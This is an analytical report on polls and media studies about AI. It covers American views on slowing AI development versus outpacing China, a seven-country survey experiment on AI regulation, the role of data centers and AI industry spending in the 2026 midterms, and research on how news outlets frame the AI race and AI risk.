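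Most respondents to the CBS News poll wanted the United States to develop AI more slowly but also faster than China. Both could happen if China also slowed down, either through an agreement or because the United States kept advanced technology from it. Many Americans support holding China back. In the June 2024 poll, 63 per cent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14 per cent disagreed. Change Research found in March 2025 that most voters favoured slowing China's AI development. If neither an agreement nor export controls work, people who want to go slowly and stay ahead will have to choose between the two.

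### Why people say both

Setting RAND's question beside the AI Policy Institute's shows how little the two measure the same thing.

| | Leadership question, 2025 | Speed question, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What respondents judged | The importance of the United States being the world leader in AI | A careful, controlled approach, or the fastest possible development to be first |
| Answers | A scale from 0, "unimportant", to 10, "critical to U.S. national interest" | Two approaches |
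| Drawback of leading | None mentioned | Release of tools that enemies could use |
| Drawback of caution | Not applicable | Another country may get extremely powerful AI first |
| Result | 72% chose 6 or more | 75% in each party chose the careful approach |

A voter can consistently rate leadership 8 out of 10 and prefer the careful approach. She may value safety more, or think that careful companies will stay ahead anyway. If both results held for the same population, at least 47 per cent would give both answers, because 72 and 75 add up to 147, which is 47 more than 100. The apparent contradiction has three plausible explanations, and each can be tested against other polls.

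Many Americans want to compete with China on AI and also want to put safety first. In Quinnipiac's poll of 1,202 adults, 69 per cent thought it important to stay competitive with China and 81 per cent thought safety should come before innovation, according to 최's story on the Korean news site Newspim, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. At least half must have said both. Change Research's poll of March 2025 also found majorities for stricter rules and for keeping America's lead. Swartz concludes that voters have two priorities and that most choose safety when they can't have both. This is well supported, though whether most choose safety depends on how pollsters describe the choice.

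**The forced choice favours caution.** Hardly anybody is against being careful, and the AI Policy Institute's options probably made caution more attractive than it would be in a real dispute. But polls by organisations with no stake in AI policy also show a preference for safety, so loaded questions from campaigners are not the whole explanation. Fox News, Harvard CAPS/Harris and Quinnipiac found clear majorities for caution. The Associated Press and NORC did not force a choice or describe any drawbacks, and human control scored over 30 points higher than competing with China.

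Loaded wording can still affect the size of the majority. None of the polls described here included information on how a Chinese lead might harm respondents, for example in a war over Taiwan. The New Majority Project's question came closest, by presenting China's lead as a matter of American safety, and it was the only one in which caution was the less popular choice. Respondents may usually choose whatever sounds safer, which would explain why they favored caution when a poll presented speed as the danger but not when it presented China as the danger.

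**Many people have no firm opinion.** The South China Morning Post reports that a third of Pew's respondents were unsure which country was ahead in AI, and it is hard to form a considered view on a race without some idea of who is leading. Changing the options can also change how many people decline to choose. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,228 people in January 2025. When the choice was between mandatory safety measures with government approval and no regulation, 73 per cent chose the safety measures, 7 per cent chose no regulation and 20 per cent were unsure. Support for no regulation rose to 18 per cent when the alternative was a ban on more powerful AI, because the ban was less attractive than the safety measures. The ban was chosen by 48 per cent, which leaves 34 per cent who chose neither.

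Every poll on the subject since 2023 has found that many more Americans want AI to slow down, or think it is moving too fast, than want it to speed up or think it is moving too slowly. Because this result has held across different wordings, it suggests that people's opinions about pace are not mostly made up on the spot. Opinion about competition with China seems less settled. Pollsters could measure the effect of wording properly by asking randomly chosen halves of one sample different questions, much as researchers did in 2018 with messages about an AI arms race.

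The evidence suggests that most Americans would like their country both to lead in AI and to develop it carefully. RAND's figures can't show that they would accept more danger to win. In the trade-off polls, many prefer caution when the loss to China is described vaguely, but these polls don't show that they would still prefer it after a Chinese breakthrough.

### Choosing regulations in seven countries

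Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between packages whose features a computer combines at random. This method makes it harder to steer respondents towards one answer. Because each feature appears in many combinations, researchers can work out how much it adds to a package's chance of being chosen.

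Each package was a proposal for regulating AI, with three features:

- its purpose, which was either to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or to strengthen technological innovation in AI;
- who would write the rules, either government authorities or technology firms;
- whether the rules would apply at the national or the international level.

Every respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They chose one from each pair and rated both. Before each set of three, they read about the benefits and risks of AI in that field, which were described at similar length.

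Safety had the largest effect. Across the seven countries, proposals to strengthen safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals to strengthen innovation. This figure understates the preference for safety, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice could not show which purpose people preferred. Dividing 12 points by the remaining 57 per cent gives a gap of 21 points, which means that people chose safety about 60 per cent of the time when a safety proposal faced an innovation proposal.

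This is a smaller majority than the 81 per cent of Americans who told Quinnipiac that safety should come before innovation, partly because the preference for safety was stronger in the United States than in most of the other countries. Respondents also had two other features to consider. Some were not reading carefully, as 39 per cent failed a demanding attention check, but Lundgren and Tallberg found only slightly stronger preferences among those who passed. Even so, a majority preferred safety without the one-sided wording used in some of the American polls.

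The Chinese and the Americans differed from the rest in different ways:

| Country | Safety or innovation | National or international rules |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Germany | Strong preference for safety | International |
| United States | Strong preference for safety | No clear preference |
| Brazil, South Africa | Somewhat weaker preference for safety | International |
| India | Modest preference for safety | International |
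| China | Leaning towards safety, not statistically significant | National |

In China, the preference for safety fell just short of statistical significance. If people there had no preference, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 per cent of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5. The preference was significant without the weights that match the sample to the population. Another answer suggests that people in China do care about safety. On average they agreed more strongly than respondents in any other country that AI requires regulation, with a score of 5.59 out of 7, compared with 5.40 in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India give more weight to growth driven by technology.

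People in the two leading AI powers thus favored international rules less than people in the other five countries. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where opinion often follows a country's competitive position. Citizens of a leading country may feel they have more to lose from international rules. The reason may be simpler in China, where respondents most strongly preferred government to company control and may trust their own government more than an international body. The preference for international rules was small, about 3 points across all seven countries, and was strongest for AI in warfare.

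Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others did. That fits the surveys of researchers and national security practitioners, who also favoured caution less than the general public did. If policymakers come mostly from this group, they may underestimate how much other citizens value safety.

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation, light regulation and national control, is the approach least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. The evidence supports them on safety but not on national control, because Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. People also rated innovation proposals above the midpoint of the scale on average, so they preferred safety without rejecting innovation.

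The experiment can't show whether people want to race, because none of the proposals mentioned a rival. Respondents who chose safety did not have to consider whether China, or the United States, would adopt the same rules. Someone who favours strict international rules might oppose them if only their own country complied.

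## Elections and the priority voters give to AI

People can worry about AI without it deciding their vote. In the American midterms of November 2026, many more voters called the cost of living a major factor in their choice than said the same of AI data centers. Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against data centers, won both houses of Congress, but it is much less clear that the issue of AI won them many votes.

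### Support without much worry in 2023

In April 2023, weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults through Prolific, an opt-in online panel, and adjusted the results to match the adult population. It estimated that 51 per cent supported a pause on some AI research and 25 per cent opposed one. Seventy per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. But 72 per cent worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot.

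Rethink Priorities asked about daily life because it suspected that answers about concern mix people's judgement of the danger with how anxious they feel. A YouGov poll shortly before had found 46 per cent at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent nuclear war. Climate change, asteroids and pandemics also came ahead of AI. Yet 22 per cent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, so many people believed in the danger without giving it much thought.

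People who expected AI to do more harm than good worried more, and this expectation predicted worry better than a belief in human extinction from AI did. Rethink Priorities suggests that people find it easier to picture losing a job than the end of humanity.

The poll did not measure how much people worried about other issues. If most Americans also worry little from day to day about crime or the national debt, the 72 per cent figure does not show that they consider AI less important than those issues.

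### Three ways to ask about priority

The most demanding method is to ask people to name issues without giving them a list. The Associated Press and NORC did this in December 2025, asking adults about the problems facing the country and the world. AI is not among the ten most common answers in AP-NORC's *2026* (2025). Taxes came tenth with 13 per cent, so at most 13 per cent named AI.

Other pollsters ask people to choose one issue from a list, which leaves out the issues they would rank second or third. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 29 per cent of voters chose the cost of living from 16 options as the country's biggest issue, and 46 per cent chose it first or second. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, cites an October NBC News poll in which only 3 per cent considered AI data centers the most important issue. The magazine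 counts even this as a rise because it assumes that nobody would have given this answer in 2024.

The third method is to have people rate each issue separately, so they can call as many important as they like. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. That put it eleventh of 16 issues, just behind abortion and gun policy and slightly ahead of the environment. The economy came first with 84 per cent. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important.

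Voters' priorities for the new Congress followed the same order. According to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, about four in ten wanted new AI laws to be a high priority, compared with eight in ten for lowering the cost of living and seven in ten for ending the war with Iran.

Senior congressional staff had expected AI to matter even less. In April 2026, only 6 per cent of those surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought AI or data centers would be among voters' top three issues, while 93 per cent named inflation.

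### The November exit polls

Exit polls are surveys of people who have voted. The one used by the big American broadcasters combines interviews at polling places with thousands of interviews before election day, and the pollster eventually weights the answers to match the election result, according to News-Press NOW's *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* (2025). CBS News reported that a single company, SSRS, conducted this polling in 2025 for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC. If it still did so in 2026, similar figures from several of these outlets come from the same poll and are not independent results.

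According to NBC figures cited by Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23 per cent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. More than half of voters called corruption "crucial", and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living, according to Boak, Yoo and Lodhi (2026) in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*. AP's *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* reports that about six in ten voters expected AI to do more to hurt society than to help it.

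| Question (2026) | AI or data centers | Cost of living or the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue facing the country, one choice | 3% | The most common answer |
| Very important to my vote | 44% | 84% |
| High priority for Congress | About 40% | About 80% |
| "Crucial" to my vote (exit poll) | 23% | About half |
| "Crucial" or "major" factor (exit poll) | 56% | About 90% |

The share of voters who seem to care about AI runs from 3 to 56 per cent, depending on the question. Headlines about a "data center election" were based on the last row, and people who thought the issue overblown cited the first. In every row, AI is far behind the cost of living. In the exit poll, 76 per cent of voters opposed a new data center in their community, so at least 20 per cent opposed one without calling the issue even a major factor.

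### AI risk, data centers and electricity bills

News organisations have described the exit-poll item differently. CBS and NBC said it was about data centers, the Associated Press said it was about AI, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* said it was about "AI and data centers". A voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of losing control of superintelligence could both have answered "crucial". The 23 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of voters moved by AI's larger dangers, and the true share is probably much lower.

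In August 2026 a team of survey researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centers and had them explain their views in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 65 per cent opposed one in their community:

| Reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment, such as water use | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
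| Distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only about one in eight raised AI itself, and that group includes people who simply dislike technology companies. The 10 per cent may understate how much bills matter, because rising electricity prices had already been an election issue a year earlier. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) describes how Democrats in Georgia unseated two Republicans on the commission that regulates utilities, after the state's main power company raised its rates six times in two years. Data centers were only part of the reason bills rose nationally, since utilities were also spending heavily on modernising the grid.

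Opinions about AI and about data centers are connected, but some voters separate them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports a CNBC poll of 1,000 registered voters in mid-October. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55 per cent wanted companies to continue developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, but more opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home (40 per cent) than supported one (29 per cent). The percentages are rough because CNBC asked only half its sample about data centers.

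Voters worry about AI itself when pollsters ask about it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September poll by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. In that poll, 58 per cent of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The poll did not measure whether these views would affect anyone's vote.

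### What the candidates did

Candidates mostly talked about data centers. In the Ohio Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown's side attacked Republican Jon Husted for voting for tax breaks for data center developers, and Brown won. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", but announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centers. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause in name only, promised a moratorium and beat him. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Ohio and Georgia.

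It is doubtful that the message itself worked. Campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post before the vote that attacks on data centers were doing poorly with voters, and Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason, which reports both points, suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers by then, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Democrats may also have used the issue most where they were already likely to struggle. Simply comparing advertisements with results can't distinguish between these explanations.

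### The AI industry's money

The AI industry spent heavily on the elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. The largest network, Leading the Future, opposes rules it thinks would hold back innovation. It had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its rival, Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

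*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), The Intercept's analysis of federal campaign finance records, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on the race of Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who had written a state law on AI safety. HR NEWS (2026) reports that about $8.2 million of that was spent against him and $13.2 million for him. Bores lost by about four points and said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI.

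Direct spending then fell sharply. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and the Public First network $1.1 million. Only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending for the whole year went to contested general-election races.

Sledge takes this as a sign that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI was. That is plausible, but donors who want allies in the next Congress have good reason to back safe candidates anyway, and in a safe seat the primary often decides who wins. The retreat may also be smaller than it looks. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the same analysis, adds that Leading the Future still had $34 million in hand and had sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware.

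Much of the advertising did not mention AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Democrat in Utah for fighting MAGA and another calling a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Committees funded by Public First Action likewise supported candidates of both parties, with both pro- and anti-Trump messages. Apparently neither side thought its position on AI was the best way to win votes. The amount they spent is therefore weak evidence of how much voters cared about AI, though it does show how much the industry cared about the election.

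Most of the competitive candidates that Leading the Future backed lost. One was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who had received over $2 million in support. But Republicans lost competitive races all over the country, so her defeat is weak evidence that the industry's support hurt her.

### Did AI change votes?

Opponents of data centers leaned Democratic. In the August survey, 48 per cent of them intended to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 per cent for the Republican. The link between opposing data centers and favoring Democrats remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits. They suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to the party's losses.

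Voting intention could equally have shaped opinions of data centers. Voters who had already decided to vote Democratic heard their candidates attack data centers and Trump defend them, and may have adopted their candidates' view. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of those backing Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, against 34 per cent of those backing Republicans. Accounting for party removes some of this effect, but not the influence of anger about prices or about Trump, which could make a person both dislike data centers and vote Democratic.

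Such anger was common. Boak and colleagues report that about two-thirds of voters said Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those voters chose Democrats. CBS News (2026) called the election clearly a referendum on Trump. It also found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans, so for them, at least, party usually outweighed the issue.

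Voters also did not see a great difference between the parties. In CNBC's poll, 32 per cent trusted Democrats more on data center expansion, 24 per cent trusted Republicans more and 27 per cent trusted neither, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*. The campaign group Climate Power claims a much larger Democratic advantage of 21 points, from an exit poll of battleground voters that it publicised after the election (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). Even a lead of that size would not show how many people changed their vote. To measure that, pollsters would need to follow the same voters from before the candidates took up the issue, or ask randomly chosen voters to compare candidates who differ only in their position on AI.

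Local ballot measures on data centers come closer to isolating the issue, because people vote on them without also choosing a party. There were 41 such measures in November, most of them proposing bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. The side against data centers won 39 by Reason's count and 40 by Talking Points Memo's. Places that hold these votes probably have unusually strong opposition already, and the results don't show whether voters think AI endangers humanity.

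## Counts of how news media describe the AI race

In 2017 and 2018, Wired, Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal all ran headlines about a new arms race in AI. In the largest count of such stories, which covers American news from 2012 to 2020, only 1.4 per cent of the articles that mentioned AI used the race narrative. The narrative was still more common than the three other ways of describing AI that the researchers looked for. Studies of AI news since ChatGPT have mostly measured how positive or alarming the coverage is, so there is little evidence of how common race stories are today.

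### How to count a frame

*Computational frame analysis revisited* describes two ways of finding the frames in news articles. Researchers can read the articles and note whatever frames emerge, or they can start from a fixed list and look for each frame on it. The second way makes very large counts possible but misses any frame not on the list.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, has counted the race narrative with a fixed list. Some of the people behind America's 2022 limits on chip exports to China had worked at CSET, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Its researchers were nevertheless critical of the arms race narrative, which they thought could lead great powers to neglect safety. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, proceeded in five steps:

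1. **Choose the outlets.** They took English-language articles by American national, newswire and trade sources from the LexisNexis database, which gave them 7.9 million articles from 325 sources. The database did not include the Washington Post or the Wall Street Journal.
2. **Define the frame.** An article used the "Competition" frame if it described AI development as a race between two or more actors, such as governments or companies. Comparisons with the Cold War and "battles for talent" also counted.
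3. **Turn the definition into search terms.** For an earlier study the team had labelled a sample of 10,000 articles. Drawing on that work, they had software look for mentions of AI within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik".
4. **Check a sample by hand.** They read 250 articles to see what the search had missed, and judged that six of them should have counted.
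5. **Report a share.** Of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, 3,207, or 2.6 per cent, used at least one of the four frames on their list.

If the search missed articles at the same rate across all those that mentioned AI as it did in the 250, where it missed six, it missed about 3,000, nearly as many as it found. Six is a small number, so the true figure could be anywhere between about 1,000 and 6,000. The share of articles with one of the four frames is therefore probably nearer 5 per cent than 2.6. Imbrie and colleagues give no figure for articles that the search counted wrongly. It might, for example, have counted a report on an "AI competition" for schoolchildren as a race story.

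A more recent Washington Post article, Tan and Li's *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices*, shows how much the count depends on the search terms. Its first sentence mentions "the competition for global dominance in artificial intelligence", where "competition" is 25 characters away from "artificial intelligence", just outside the limit. The headline's "AI race" is not among the example terms that Imbrie and colleagues list, although their full set of search patterns might catch it. The count also doesn't record what an article says about the race, so it can include one arguing that there is no AI race. Even if the search found Tan and Li's article, the count would miss its main point, which is that Chinese AI leaders increasingly think they are running a different race from the Americans.

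### What the CSET studies found

For its first study, *Mainframes* (2020), CSET searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs, and recorded why articles used the Competition frame. Most of the articles with the frame used it to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to call for a change of policy or criticised the frame itself. Both were more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion as well as news, than in Reuters. The number of race articles rose from 2012, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. CSET took this as a sign that reporting on AI had become more varied.

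*Contending Frames* widened the search and added three frames for comparison. "Killer Robots" covers weapons that choose and attack targets without human supervision, "World Without Work" covers AI replacing human labour, and "Economic Gold Rush" covers AI creating enormous wealth.

| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
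| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Imbrie and colleagues write that the Competition frame "predominates", meaning that it was the most common of these four frames. In 2020 it was about as common as the other three together, but only about one AI article in 77 used it. Most articles used none of the four frames. Many were plain financial reporting, advertised a product or mentioned AI only in passing.

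Race stories multiplied because the database contained far more articles about AI, not because a larger share of them described a race. The 728 Competition articles from 2020 were 1.3 per cent of that year's AI articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. So 2020 accounts for 43 per cent of all the Competition articles and about 45 per cent of all the AI articles in the nine years.

The Competition frame's share peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled out. Imbrie and colleagues nonetheless conclude that outlets for general readers "converged" on the frame, and suggest that foreign policy writing between 2012 and 2015 may have encouraged a wider public to see AI as a competition. The evidence for this is thin. After 2015 the frame persisted more than it spread, and the figures do not show whether general reporters took it from foreign policy writers.

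PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases for companies and other organisations, supplied 43 per cent of the AI articles and 30 per cent of those with the Competition frame. Leaving them out raises the Competition frame's share of AI articles over the nine years from 1.4 to about 1.7 per cent. In the New York Times, the share was roughly 3 per cent. The newspaper used the Killer Robots frame slightly more often than the Competition frame (121 articles against 105), while CNN used the Competition frame about twice as often as the Killer Robots frame (119 against 55).

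The count also combines the race between countries with the race between companies. AI companies made up 36 per cent of the organisations mentioned in Competition articles, and Google was mentioned most. Foreign governments made up 1.4 per cent, but that understates the international side, because the count of organisations leaves out political leaders such as Donald Trump, the person mentioned most in Competition articles. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that future studies should count the two races separately.

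### The race in an American and a Hong Kong newspaper

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A ‘New Arms Race’?*, focused on the contest between the United States and China. They compared the Washington Post with the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. They combined manual coding with a software search of 3,055 texts for listed terms and for the names of people, places and organisations.

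The two newspapers described AI's potential and versatility similarly but differed on risk and conflict. The Washington Post was more critical of AI, while the South China Morning Post presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence. Coverage that treats AI mainly as a source of growth can make falling behind in the race look like a loss of income and influence, but the race itself can also become a concern if AI is presented as dangerous.

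The difference fits the polls, in which people in China are much more favourable to AI than Americans. But one newspaper cannot represent a country's media, and most people in mainland China do not get their news from an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong.

### More coverage, and more talk of danger

ChatGPT greatly increased the amount of news about AI. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They wanted the news most people see, so they used 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. They left out sites that require a subscription, including the New York Times and the Washington Post.

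The average number of articles per month rose from 132 before the release to 842 after, a little over sixfold, though according to their abstract media attention rose tenfold. Even the sixfold figure may be somewhat too high, because the team found the articles through Google, which may favour newer pages.

The team then used a program that labels the situation a sentence describes. In a sentence about artists warning against AI images, for example, it identifies a warning, who gives it and what it is about. Linguists call these situations "semantic frames", which are much narrower than the frames that CSET counted. Ryazanov and colleagues picked out the semantic frames that involve danger, such as warnings, risks, attacks and weapons. The share of articles with at least one of them rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Because coverage also grew, the number of such articles rose from about 50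 a month to about 377.

A word such as "risk" does not show whether AI is the danger or the remedy, so two people each read 400 sentences that contained danger-related language. One judged AI to be the source of danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. The sample contained only sentences that mentioned some danger, so these figures do not show how much of all coverage was negative. Many of the later sentences concerned fraud or other abuse of AI, and about 30 per cent referred to broad or unspecified threats. By contrast, the share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence was about 1.9 per cent both before and after the release.

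Ryazanov and colleagues did not count stories about the AI race, but the closest of their danger categories covers hostile encounters, such as battles and fights. Its share of all labels rose from 0.12 to 0.16 per cent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The share of warnings tripled over the same period, so the growth in talk of danger was much clearer than any growth in talk of conflict.

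### Too positive, too alarming or too close to industry?

Researchers disagree about the tone of AI news. A literature review by Ryazanov and colleagues reports that most studies from before ChatGPT found it positive overall, and their own results suggest that it then became more alarmist. A 2018 Reuters Institute study of British media called the debate "industry-led". Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different newspapers and years and use different measures.

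*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) clearly shows the effect of the choice of newspaper. The study covers 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Three trained coders recorded whether each article gave more weight to the benefits of AI or to its drawbacks, which included technical failings as well as risks.

| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
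|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| All three | 208 | 46% | 37% |

Benefits lead by 9 points overall, but the business-focused Wall Street Journal supplied nearly half the articles. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42 to 40 per cent. A study of the Washington Post alone would have found the coverage negative.

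The choice of measure matters at least as much. At least 64 per cent of the same 208 articles mentioned some cost of AI, because many of the mainly positive ones also included a drawback. A researcher who counted every article that mentions a problem, much as Ryazanov and colleagues counted articles with any language of danger, could accurately report that most coverage raised problems, while one who weighed costs against benefits could just as accurately report that the coverage was more positive than negative.

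Vicsek and colleagues found little hype or doom in these newspapers. Extravagant promises were rare, and complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier ones were more common. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The period was also quiet for AI news, since the number of articles had fallen after 2019 and did not surge until 2023.

The study provides some evidence for the charge that industry leads the debate. About three-quarters of the articles cited someone from a company or business, and only eight cited an activist. The tone also varied greatly with the sources:

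| Sources cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product discussed | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The people with a stake included university researchers who described their own systems. Articles that cited such sources may have been positive partly because of their subjects. A reporter covering a new product will naturally call its makers, while one investigating a biased algorithm will look elsewhere. Newspapers also differed in how much they relied on these sources. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38 per cent in the New York Times still stressed the costs, compared with 7 per cent in the Wall Street Journal.

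Coverage can also be both alarming and led by industry, as when an article quotes Sam Altman on the risk of extinction. In May 2023, the last month Ryazanov and colleagues studied, the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on that risk. Ryazanov and colleagues found that words for people in leadership positions became more common after ChatGPT's release, though they did not check who was speaking in each article.

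*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted the AI harms described in news articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, right-leaning outlets most often reported on malicious actors and the misuse of AI, and left-leaning outlets on social, economic and environmental harm. Israeli and Indian outlets paid less attention to social, economic and environmental harm than outlets in the other four countries did. The study retrieved only 31,252 of 178,172 articles, partly because of paywalls, so it describes free news better than subscription newspapers.

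### The cautious tone of North American news

Some of the alarm in American coverage may have little to do with AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The researchers collected 8,924 articles about AI from January 2022 to September 2024, and 4,000 articles on other subjects. They used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the moral of each article in a sentence, condense it into a few keywords and classify the article as positive, neutral or negative.

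North American articles about AI were more likely than those from the other regions to have a moral of caution, with keywords such as "risk", "greed" and "bias". They were less likely to have a moral about progress, cooperation or "competitiveness". The competitiveness finding is the study's closest link to the race narrative, though a company or a country can be competitive without being in a race.

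North American news was also gloomier about other subjects:

| Share of articles judged negative | About AI | About other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

A cautionary moral was 15.1 percentage points more common in AI articles from North America than in those from elsewhere. The gap fell to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman allowed for how negative the articles were. North American articles about AI were also less negative than the region's other articles. Piper and Pearman conclude that a general habit of negative reporting largely explains the caution in North American coverage of AI.

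The second figure may understate how much AI itself worries North American journalists. An article can be negative because its author thinks AI is dangerous, so adjusting for negativity can remove some of the concern the researchers wanted to measure. The comparison with other subjects is more convincing, because worry about AI cannot explain why articles on unrelated subjects were also negative.

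The language models are another source of uncertainty. Human readers found 96 per cent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 per cent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, but the two models' rankings of the most common keywords showed only low or moderate agreement. The 5-point gap still appeared when Piper and Pearman analysed each model's answers separately and when they left out any one newspaper.

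### Race stories and horse-race journalism

In *Jockeying for attention* (Reynolds Journalism Institute, 2024), Andy Lee Roth and Shealeigh Voitl compare stories about the AI race with "horse-race" coverage of elections, which concentrates on who is ahead and pays less attention to what the candidates would do. They argue that stories about which company or country is winning distract readers from how AI will affect work, the environment and the public. They recommend reporting "not the odds, but the stakes", advice they take from Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University.

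Roth and Voitl take their evidence from research on elections, which they say has found that horse-race coverage can increase distrust of politicians and the news media, lead to inaccurate reporting of polls and leave the public uninformed. Such coverage also often exaggerates the strengths of the leader and the weaknesses of those behind. Roth and Voitl see the same tendency in a Wall Street Journal article on "How Apple Fell Behind in the AI Arms Race". They cite no study that tested whether race stories about AI have these effects.

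Race stories about AI could mislead people more than horse-race stories about elections do, because they imply an agreed finish line that AI development does not have. An election has a fixed date, agreed rules and a winner, so a report on who is ahead concerns something that will be settled. Roth and Voitl quote the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who says that horses run along a track but AI does not progress in a straight line, so recent advances are a poor guide to future ones.

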